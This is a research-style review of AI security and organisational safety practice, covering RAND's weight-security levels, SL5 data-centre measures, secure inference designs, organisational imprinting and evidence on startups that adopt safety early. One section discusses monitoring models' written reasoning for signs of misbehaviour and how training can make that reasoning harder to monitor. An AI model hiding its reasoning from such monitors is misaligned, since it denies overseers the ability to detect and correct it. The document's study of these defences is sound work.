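*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers | One measure added at this level |
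|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
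| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work could take years. It generally advised companies to complete one level before starting the next. But a company that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels before it finishes the lower ones.

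The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but nobody has shown that a company with every SL5 measure would withstand an attack by one of those states.

### What has to start early

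Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out the measures that developers must plan years ahead to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their main concern is a lab whose AI systems do most of its research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody can design and build a secure data centre in six months, so labs would have to do the slow work before they know whether they need it.

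Some invented numbers show when that is worthwhile. Suppose the first year of a three-year project goes on design and permits and costs $15 million. There is a 20 percent chance that the lab will ever need the building, and if it does, each year without one will cause $200 million of harm. Doing the first year's work in advance shortens the gap by a year, which is worth 0.2 × 200 = $40 million on average. If the need never arises, the $15 million is wasted, an expected loss of 0.8 × 15 = $12 million. Preparing is clearly the better choice for society. But if only a quarter of the harm would fall on the lab, its own expected benefit is $10 million, and it does better to wait. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that AI companies are in roughly this position, because they bear only a fraction of the damage that a breach could do. (Sella Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's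 2024 report.)

Construction is the most obvious slow measure. The standard borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure with shielding against radio signals, because computers give off faint emissions from which a spy can reconstruct data. The racks that hold the most sensitive machines need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces a signal to one ten-billionth of its power. In a finished data centre, builders would have to reseal every opening for power and cooling around machines that the owner wants to keep running. Closing the site would make the work easier but leave expensive chips idle for months.

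The standard also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection can send out 100 kilobytes a second, copying them takes

(2 × 10¹²) / 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days

The same connection could still carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. But a company that trains one model across several data centres constantly sends large updates between them, and it could no longer do so over a network. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training impossible. A developer whose research is organised around several sites would therefore have to change both how and where it trains. Microsoft's old identity system was similarly hard to change because so many services relied on it.

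Chips have to be ready even earlier than buildings. The standard calls for AI chips that keep their memory closed to the host computer, encrypt what they send one another and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they send the design to the factory, because nobody can add them later. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer part of this protection but rely on the main processor for some of it. To get the full protection, a running data centre would have to replace its chips. Its owner will eventually want newer ones anyway, so each generation is a chance to catch up, but only if customers asked the manufacturer for the features years before. Developers might avoid replacing chips by running only software that someone has checked for leaks, but this would complicate their own work.

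Vetting staff also takes time. The standard sorts employees into five levels, and only those at the highest may enter the secure area without an escort. At least two of them must be present at all times. If people work there day and night, that takes 2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4 full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays or escorts for repair crews. A company with a running data centre has already hired its technicians under looser rules, and some may fail the new checks. Private companies can't investigate replacements as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

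IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on input from 21 experts, also concludes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. This is expert judgement, and nobody seems to have compared the cost of securing the same data centre early and late. Nevo wants the US government to study whether existing sites can be upgraded, so that question is apparently still open.

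### A building made for the purpose

A developer that adopts security measures late may not need to upgrade its old data centre. It can build a secure one and move the model there, since the weights are only a large file. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for a secure data centre that would run models developers have already trained elsewhere.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes. These devices physically allow data to travel in only one direction, so an attacker who gets a message in cannot use the same route to get the weights out. Engineers keep the most important components as simple as possible and prove mathematically that they behave as intended. RAND says organisations can build these centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

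That is more optimistic than its 2024 verdict, but the new design is also meant for fewer uses. The software is fixed, few people may enter, and connections to the outside are limited, which rules out most commercial uses. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work there. A developer might protect a finished model fairly soon while the systems that train its next one remain exposed. Moving a model there also does nothing about copies already stolen.

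Even when a design is ready, funding and constructing the building takes time. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that only run models. These could be used to test the technology, train staff, and house a model that turned out to be dangerous after its developer had trained it. The developer would then have to wait only for the model to be transferred, rather than years for a building, provided that someone else had already built a site with spare capacity.

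### The case against building early

Much of the evidence for urgency comes from people who campaign for these measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes strong security and containment as the route to a safe future. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the Security Level 5 (SL5) standard, also runs an organisation she founded to make SL5 achievable, which is building mock data centres, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme. Such campaigners have a reason to stress how long the measures take. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but its acknowledgements say that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

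Anyone familiar with chipmaking can confirm that manufacturers fix a chip's features before production. But the case for starting construction now depends heavily on a forecast that AI companies will need to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028.

Security needs may also change before the building is finished. Limiting the flow of data out of a lab protects weights because they are so large, but a competitor could also gain a great deal from the lab's research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these fit into a short conversation or a glance at a screen. If the ideas turn out to be the more valuable target, a lab that spent its budget on shielded racks will have protected the wrong thing. Even for weights, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the output it has to send, and say a lab would need other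 controls if that stopped being true.

There is also no settled design to build. The standard is a first draft, and Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how strong the shielding must be or whether each secure area needs its own rack, room or building. A company that builds now may choose a design that later proves wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, which leaves companies to treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to fill this gap with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft on the computing environment. But the draft does not cover the parts with the longest lead times. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it leaves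 the building, the site perimeter, the supply chain and staff to a related initiative.

But a company that builds now without security measures also commits itself to a design. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. The objection is therefore strongest against building a full-scale SL5 site to an uncertain specification, and much weaker against cheap preparation that leaves the design open, such as asking chipmakers for security features, running a pilot or choosing a site with room for a secure hall.

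### Lead times in software

Some software measures also depend on earlier decisions. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. The text's readability and informativeness depend on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI already uses such checks and aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, which could make the text less useful. It also plans to publish test results for its new reasoning models, so outsiders can see whether the models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

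A developer that ignored monitoring during training can still add a monitor to the finished model, but the model may give it little useful information. The developer would then have to retrain the model or wait for the next one, though either takes less time than constructing a building.

Monitoring inside a company poses a different difficulty because engineers must connect it to each system where models are trained, tested or used. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most capable models only in 2026, after an outside review. A company can avoid adding to this work with each new system by making the connection part of the standard setup, much as Meta's engineers wrote shared code that recorded data lineage for every team that used it.

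## Founding teams and the place of safety staff

Engineers who want to add monitoring at an established company have to persuade other teams to let them connect it. Those teams have their own deadlines, and some of their working habits may be as old as the company. A late safety measure can therefore be difficult to introduce even when the technical work is easy.

The idea that founding conditions leave a lasting imprint goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who observed in 1965 that organisations often keep the form that was usual when their industry arose. In 2013, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more strictly as a process in which an organisation takes on some features of its surroundings during a short period when they easily shape it, then keeps those features after the surroundings have changed a great deal. By this definition, a lab founded when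 nobody tested models before release carries an imprint only if it still skips the tests after they have become normal elsewhere.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman wrote in 1984 that an organisation has structural inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than its surroundings change. By this definition, a company that needs a year to set up a review board has little inertia if its products change once a decade, but a lot if it releases a new model every few months.

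*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) repeats the 1984 ranking of which features of an organisation are hardest to change, with mission first, then form of authority, core technology and marketing. A university replaces textbooks all the time but could hardly switch from liberal arts to vocational training. By the same reasoning, a company can easily add a safety team that writes reports, but a team that can hold back a product is harder to add because it changes who has authority over whom.

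### What Silicon Valley founders had in mind

Founders' influence is difficult to measure because few founders write down how they intend to run a company. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies interviewed them instead. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes the project's sample of 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of them first visited in 1994 and 1995. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old. Interviewers asked a founder whether he or she had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive how the firm was currently organised.

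The founders' answers differed on why employees would stay, how the firm would choose them and what would coordinate their work. The researchers identified 36 possible combinations, but many founders described one of five. The counts below, from Hannan and colleagues, cover 156 firms.

| Founder's model | Why people stay | How the firm chooses them | What coordinates the work | Founders | Firms with the same model later |
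|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
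| None of the five | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

By this count, 60 percent of firms kept their type, and 49 percent changed at least one of the three elements. The two groups overlap because a firm outside the five types can change an element and still fit none of them. The researchers counted unclear answers as engineering, so the engineering row probably includes some founders who had no real plan.

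Part of this persistence comes from founders' opinions. If the founder still runs the company and still considers testing a waste of time, that is enough to explain why the company doesn't test. An imprint on the organisation, unlike a founder's opinion, should last after the founder leaves. Among the firms that supplied data on staff turnover, 57 percent of those still run by a founder had changed none of the three elements, compared with 23 percent of those run by someone else. So a good deal depended on who ran the company, although some boards may have hired a new chief executive precisely to change things.

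The founder's original model predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later, while the current chief executive's model did not, which suggests a real imprint. However, *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a working paper that uses US Census data, finds that staff turnover rose after founders left, including some who died prematurely, and that it rose more in older and larger startups. Founders evidently still keep staff at a company long after its early days, so stable behaviour in a ten-year-old lab may owe a lot to a founder who is still there.

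### What happened when firms changed

Baron and colleagues had turnover data from 101 firms, where on average 13 percent of employees left each year. Their simplest estimate relates the square root of that percentage to the number of elements that had changed:

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × elements changed

This gives 2.594² ≈ 6.7 percent a year with no change, 10.6 percent with one change and 20.9 percent with all three. The paper reports a gap of only 3.92 points between none and three because the researchers squared the effect without first adding the constant. The effect was about as strong when they controlled for the firm's size, age, industry and changes of chief executive.

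Most of the people who left seem to have been long-serving employees. Firms that had changed more had a smaller share of staff with at least five years' service and a larger share with six months or less, even after the researchers controlled for overall turnover. Among the 54 firms with complete data, those with higher turnover had slower revenue growth.

Hannan and colleagues then followed the firms until June 2001, and 28 of 154 failed. A firm that had changed its model but had not hired an outsider as chief executive was about 3.3 times as likely to fail in any given month as one that had done neither. The standard error implied by their figures gives a plausible range of roughly 1.2 to 9 times, so it is fairly certain that the risk was higher, but unclear by how much.

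They conclude that changing the model does more harm than bringing in an outside chief executive, which had no clear effect on failure. The comparison is shaky because only 18 firms had hired an outsider and kept the model, and the estimate for them is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fourfold increase in failures.

Trouble may also have led some firms both to change their model and to fail. Hannan said, in an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and founders described pressure from investors when money was short. The link with turnover remained after Baron and colleagues accounted for layoffs, lawsuits and financial crises, but such comparisons can still mislead. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that startups that replaced a founder did worse in a simple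 comparison. They then used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any one startup, and found that replacing founders improved performance. The Stanford researchers had no such outside event to use, so the threefold risk they found may partly reflect difficulties the firms already had.

### Adding a safety team to such a firm

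Safety is not part of any of the five models, and a company can hire a few safety researchers without changing its model. Formal release reviews do affect the model. The engineering and bureaucracy models differ only in what coordinates the work, so an engineering firm that makes launches depend on written procedures has moved towards bureaucracy. Changing from engineering to bureaucracy was common, with 12 of the 49 engineering firms having done so, and it was less disruptive than most changes. If a release rule counted as one full change of model, the formula would imply about four extra departures a year for every hundred employees. This is probably too high, because a rule about launches is a smaller change than a new way of running the whole firm.

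A lab built around star researchers might have more to lose, since it promised them autonomy. Only one star firm in the turnover data became a bureaucracy. Its turnover was very high, but one firm is weak evidence.

Starting early may help because of the people it attracts. Baron and colleagues were surprised to find that firms that had been bureaucracies from the start had turnover as low as any. The founder of one such firm wrote the employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and introduced written performance reviews in the first year, when the firm was still small. The researchers suspect that founders like her hired people who were ready to work in a more mature organisation. By analogy, a lab that reviews every release from its first product onward would lose some applicants but have fewer employees to win over later.

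The Stanford firms resembled AI developers in some respects. They were young, paid people partly in shares and competed for scarce specialists who could easily find another job. Founders in medical technology and research chose the star model in 42 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent in other industries, and AI labs with academic founders may resemble that group. But the typical firm in the study had about 40 employees, while the largest AI developers have thousands, and some of them belong to companies that are decades old. Evidence from inside large companies is more useful for understanding these developers.

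### Ethics staff in large companies

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or those with the worst experiences may have been legally unable to.

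Most interviewees said their colleagues were friendly and agreed with their aims, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product teams often consulted the interviewees only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, which left little time to change anything. Consultations at the design stage went much better. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Gabriel, thought early contact would remove most of the anger and wondered why teams came to the ethics review so late.

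The companies judged teams by "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern called James had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also made the work harder. James had three bosses in three months, and staff who relied on personal relationships could lose them whenever managers rearranged the teams.

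Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, meaning that a company's published policies, daily practice and outcomes have little to do with one another. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Those companies had announced a practice that may not have been able to change many decisions.

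More recent evidence suggests practice is still uneven. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Managers and requirements analysts were more likely than others to build ethics guidelines into development, while security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control. People at mid-sized companies and in government described sturdier arrangements than those at small or loosely organised ones. Growth therefore does not always make safety practices harder to maintain, since a small firm may lack the structure to support them. The answers are self-reports, largely from a paid online panel, and concern ethical principles in general rather than tests for dangerous abilities. The paper also cites research by Reuel and others, who found that companies'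 structures can make them look better prepared than they are in practice.

### Who can stop a release

Becker (2025) points out in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* that researchers still know little about how imprinting happens. The interviews suggest some more specific ways a company's early arrangements could hold back a safety team. In each case, a rival explanation is that management doesn't want the practice.

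Authority to stop a release is the right to hold back a product until it meets some condition, without needing the consent of the person responsible for launching it. A chief executive may still overrule the holder of this right, but has to do so knowingly. Safety staff without this authority can only advise, as was the case for most of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed. One, called Dave, left his company partly because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection.

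The longer a company operates without safety staff, the harder it can become to introduce safety review. Suppose a chatbot company hires its first safety specialist in its third year. By then its managers have planned a dozen launches with no time for review, and its sales staff have promised dates to customers. Each further launch on that schedule makes a two-week delay for review seem more unreasonable.

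Yet the chief executive could grant the authority in a one-page memo. Some interviewees contrasted AI ethics with security and privacy, where companies already had formal checks. Microsoft took two years to make its security reviews routine, which shows that an old company can accept such checks and gives a fair measure of how long inertia lasts when leaders want the change. If a developer lets its security staff delay a launch but gives its safety staff no such power, inertia is a poor excuse. Interviewees named weak support from leaders as their main problem.

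### What earns a promotion

If promotion depends on launches and user numbers, an engineer who spends a month on a safety problem lowers their chance of promotion. Ali and colleagues found that this put people's careers at odds with careful work. Over time, the people who do well by these measures become the managers who choose the next managers, and they have little reason to doubt the system that promoted them.

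This choice, too, is up to management. Someone once told Dave that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's North Star metrics, and no old software or data prevents the chief executive from doing so.

But a willing chief executive would still have to decide what to measure. When ethics staff gave engineers tools that compared a model's accuracy across demographic groups, the engineers asked whether the target was 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody had an answer. This difficulty is a third explanation, separate from lock-in and unwillingness, because a new company would face it too. It applies less to practices that a manager can check directly, such as finishing tests for dangerous abilities before launch. A developer that leaves those practices out of performance reviews has probably chosen to.

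### Who gets hired next

Founders choose the first employees, who then help choose the others. If the first employees left at the average rate in the Stanford data, 13 percent a year, about 57 percent (0.87⁴) would still be there after four years, so people hired for speed could shape a company for years.

Growth weakens this effect. If the company also doubles its workforce every year, the original employees make up only 0.87² / 4 ≈ 19 percent of the staff after two years. A fast-growing AI developer can therefore change the makeup of its staff quickly if it changes its hiring criteria. The early employees will hold many of the senior posts and will probably interview the newcomers, so they have more influence than their 19 percent share suggests. But if a developer has quadrupled in size and still has hardly any safety staff, its managers have had many chances to hire them and have hired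 other people instead.

Hiring people with the right job titles may not be enough. Baldwin and colleagues found that familiarity with ethical principles varied more among people in the same role than between roles.

### What the new team has to ask of others

A safety team that is added late depends on other people's work. The ethics staff in the interviews needed product teams to pay for new data, relabel old data, find time for tests and explain how their models worked. Some teams regarded all this as someone else's responsibility.

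As a company grows, a safety specialist has to ask more teams to adopt each measure. Suppose a measure works only if every team adopts it, and each team independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. With two teams, the chance that all agree is 0.9² = 81 percent. With ten teams it is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent, and with thirty it is about 4 percent. A specialist who joins when there are two teams can settle the matter in an informal conversation, but one who joins when there are thirty needs an order from senior management. A reorganisation may also undo any informal agreements the specialist has already made.

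Of the four mechanisms, this one best fits the idea that early choices make later safety measures harder to adopt, because each new team adds to the work whether or not anyone intends it. Management can replace thirty negotiations with one instruction, but the teams still have to carry it out. Meta's privacy repair went on for years after its leaders began spending heavily on it, so unwillingness at the top is a weak explanation for how long it took.

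## Whether startups that adopt early do measurably better

If safety review is easier to introduce when a company has two teams than when it has thirty, startups that begin early should be better off later. They might raise more money, survive longer, cause fewer incidents or spend less on complying with new laws. These outcomes can conflict, since a startup that turns away a risky customer may prevent an incident but later run out of money.

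To learn whether adopting early helps, researchers have to compare startups that adopted a practice early with similar ones that adopted the same practice late. Adopters could do better than startups that never adopt because the practice is useful, even if its timing doesn't matter.

### Why adopters may have been better all along

A selection effect is a difference between adopters and other firms that existed before adoption and that adoption did not cause. Take 200 invented startups, half of them well run. Each year, 4 percent of the well-run startups and 12 percent of the others have a serious incident. Suppose 80 of the well-run startups and 20 of the others adopt a testing policy that has no effect at all. The yearly incidents in each group of 100 would then be

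adopters: 0.04 × 80 + 0.12 × 20 = 5.6

others: 0.04 × 20 + 0.12 × 80 = 10.4

A useless policy would appear to cut incidents almost in half.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety. It found that the certificate attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Certification can also attract more dangerous workplaces, because firms in dangerous industries have more reason to want a certificate.

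Reverse causation means that the supposed result of adoption is actually its cause. A startup that has just raised $20 million can afford a safety specialist, which makes safety staff appear to help with fundraising. Another startup may hire the same specialist after leaking its customers' data, making safety staff appear to harm security. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) allowed for influence in both directions between compliance and security at 243 hospitals. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security.

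The effect of early adoption on startups is also hard to measure because many startups close, and a survey reaches only those still in business. If early safety spending had bankrupted some startups, the survey would miss them.

### What AI startups told researchers

The most detailed evidence on AI startups comes from Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*. Between January and March 2021, they surveyed founders, technical heads and other executives at AI startups. They received replies from 225 startups, about 6 percent of those contacted. Their main analysis covers 160 firms, which were on average about four years old and had 36 employees. Almost 80 percent of replies came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

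Of the 160 startups, 93 (58 percent) had a set of ethical AI principles. Thirty-seven said they had turned down business to follow these principles, 33 said they had stopped using some training data, and 10 said they had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had done at least one of these. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, which summarizes a later version of the survey, reports that 40 percent had never given anything up to follow their policy.

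A startup that has dropped data or refused a customer has probably changed a decision because of its principles, while one that has only published principles may not have. But the answers are self-reported, and Bessen and colleagues warn that some startups might have done these things without any principles.

Startups that worked with another technology firm to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles than similar startups that did not. Startups that had hired someone, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the GDPR were 24 points more likely to have them. Each estimate has a plausible range of roughly 7 to 40 points. Large technology firms may teach their partners to adopt principles, or they may prefer partners that already have them, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

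The paper's abstract names a third predictor, earlier funding from institutional investors, but the detailed results are less clear. Taken alone, funding at Series A (usually the first big round after seed money) or later went with a 25-point *lower* chance of having principles. The researchers then added whether a startup had raised any money before 2020, and allowed the two kinds of funding to interact. The estimate for a startup with both, compared with a startup with neither, is

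−0.470 − 0.062 + 0.366 = −0.166

or about 17 points lower. Startups with both kinds of funding were more likely to have principles only in comparison with those that had raised early money without a Series A. This is weak support for the idea that well-funded startups adopt more readily.

Startups with a data-sharing partner were also 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. Those with experience of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped data. The published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, also reports that startups with principles more often offered training on unconscious bias, sought expert advice and looked for more varied training data.

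The startups without principles may have had a business reason for not adopting them. They were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market, and 45 of 58 used neural networks, which often need a lot of data. Principles that might force a firm to discard data are a bigger disadvantage when its product depends on having plenty. A new company in such a market would face that disadvantage from the start, so this explanation doesn't require lock-in.

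The survey cannot show whether adopting early helps. The researchers asked whether a startup had principles, but not when it adopted them or whether it did so before its first release. They also did not ask about incidents. They adjusted for size, location and differences between the firms that replied and those that didn't, but could not adjust for how well each firm was managed.

### Investors and costly acts

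*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) compared answers from 376 startups with their funding. Having an ethics policy, which Impink calls a "(weak) signal", was unrelated to raising more money. But dropping data, turning down business and hiring programmers from minorities were each associated with more funding.

Economists would expect a signal that takes little effort to send to carry little information. Any startup can publish a page of principles in an afternoon, so an investor learns almost nothing from reading it. Refusing a customer, however, reduces revenue. A startup with 20 equal customers loses 5 percent of its revenue by dropping one, while a startup with two loses half. The first can afford to refuse far more easily, so an investor who hears about a refusal learns that the startup has other customers.

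For the same reason, the link with funding does not show that ethical conduct attracts money. Strong startups may both refuse business more often and raise more, even if investors never hear about the refusals. Popular startups also get more offers, so they have more chances to turn one down. Investors may still value restraint, perhaps because it lowers the risk of a scandal, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the startup's general strength.

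Proof that early adoption helps startups raise money would not show that it also reduces harm to the public. Investors may reward a startup for avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity while it continues to do harm that nobody traces back to it.

### Principles as a message to recruits

Principles could also help a company hire. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that AI scientists often favour responsible AI and are scarce enough to bargain for it. Their research assistants searched the web for principles from 8,734 firms involved in AI and found them at only 125, or 1.4 percent. This is far below the 58 percent in the startup survey, partly because Ahmed and Jia counted only official statements published in English and included any firm that had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019, however little AI research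 it did.

They measured demand for AI scientists by counting advertisements for AI jobs that required a PhD, averaged over three years and put on a logarithmic scale. For each extra unit on that scale, the odds that a firm had principles were 22 percent higher. For a firm with a 5 percent chance of having principles, a 22 percent rise in the odds brings that chance to about 6 percent. The effect is modest for one unit but larger for firms that recruit very heavily.

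Several other results fit their explanation. Firms with greater demand for deep learning specialists, who were the hardest to find, were more likely to have principles, but demand for other AI scientists did not predict them. Firms that published AI research were also more likely to have principles, while those with more AI patents were not. The likelihood was also higher for firms whose scientists wrote more papers with universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place.

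A rival explanation is that firms doing advanced research notice the dangers themselves. Ahmed and Jia report that when they considered research output and demand for deep learning scientists together, only demand still predicted whether a firm had principles. That supports their explanation, but firms that want many such scientists may differ from others in ways that neither measure captures.

They did not test whether principles brought in more applicants or better ones. Their analysis of the texts suggests a reason to doubt it, because the principles are very similar from firm to firm. A scientist choosing between two employers learns little if both promise fairness, privacy and transparency. A recruit would have learned more from Google's withdrawal from a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, which Google attributed to a conflict with its new principles.

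The findings also provide little evidence about startups, since 86 of the 125 firms with principles were listed on a stock exchange and the main estimates come from 496 firms with published accounts. A startup that can't match a large company's salaries might gain more from a reputation for safety, and the research on imprinting suggests that its early recruits could shape the company for years. But nobody has shown that adopting principles early helps startups in this way.

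Ahmed and Jia used archive.org, which stores old copies of web pages, to find the year each firm's principles first appeared online. Researchers can use this method to date a public commitment without relying on anyone's memory, but it is harder to find out when the commitment began to affect decisions.

### What privacy law did to young firms

The GDPR offers a partial test because it forced companies to adopt privacy practices on a date they did not choose. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology firms in the European Union with those in the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to US firms, EU firms raised less money in total, made fewer deals and raised less per deal after the law took effect.

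According to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, total investment in the EU stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while it grew by 50 percent in the United States and elsewhere. Researchers who measure GDPR's effect by comparing Europe with the United States assume that Europe would otherwise have followed the American trend. If something else caused the American boom, they will attribute too much of the gap to GDPR.

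Later work suggests that the law affected startups partly through foreign investors. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that US investors made fewer deals in the EU after the law took effect, especially in newer and data-related firms. These investors moved towards ventures closer to home and more often invested alongside others, particularly with a European investor in the lead. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also found that US investors took part less often as the sole or lead investor. A young firm could therefore lose an experienced backer as well as money.

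Small firms may have suffered more than large ones in other ways. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, Kang and Kao found that small drug companies lost many development partnerships after the GDPR, while large ones lost few. But AdExchanger reports that European startups selling privacy and security products received 50 percent more investments a month after the law's announcement.

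These studies suggest that privacy rules can be expensive for a young company, at least in its first years under them. They don't show whether starting on privacy early reduces the expense. A startup that had recorded the purpose of its data from the beginning should have had less to fix in 2018, and investors might have been less wary of it. To test this, researchers would have to compare European startups that already had such records with similar ones that did not, but these studies compare Europe with the United States, or small firms with large ones.

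### Hospitals that acted before a breach

Hospitals provide a closer comparison of early and late adopters, because US law requires them to disclose data breaches and there are detailed records of their security spending. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) summarises a study of 2,386 hospitals over five years. Security investments made before any breach were associated with lower failure rates than those made in response to one, and were more cost-effective. But these early investments did less good when hospitals made them under outside pressure.

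We would expect this pattern if early adoption works, but the comparison has a selection problem because a hospital that invests in response to a breach has already had one. It may have had weaker defences or more determined attackers from the start, which would also make a second breach more likely.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied over 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished substantive adopters, which make a practice part of their daily routines, from symbolic adopters, which adopt it mainly to look respectable. Spending more on security reduced breaches only for substantive adopters, and the benefit took time to appear. Starting early would then help by giving a practice more years to become routine, but a startup that bought security software on its first day and never trained anyone to use it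 would gain nothing.

The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters rather than observing it directly. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time, with the help of characteristics such as size and age. Because breaches helped define the groups, there is reason for some caution about the finding that one group was better at preventing them.

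*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) used actual adoption dates to study 211 listed US manufacturers that had obtained the workplace safety certificate. It compared each firm's results around the time of certification with what would otherwise have been expected. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved, especially in firms with complex operations. Safety can evidently pay for itself in some industries. But listed manufacturers adopt such standards long after their founding, so the result is also mildly encouraging for late starters.

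### What the AI evidence leaves out

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI startups that adopt a safety practice early have fewer incidents than those that adopt it late. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106, and only two included controlled experiments. Startups had more trouble than large technology companies supporting responsible AI work, mainly because they were under pressure to survive. Deng and colleagues call for studies that follow practices over long periods.

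*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closer. It examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for signs that each company had followed rules such as the EU AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release. It found full or partial compliance with the Act in 87.5 percent of cases where the company's own monitoring had detected the problem, but in only 5.3 percent of cases where outsiders had found it.

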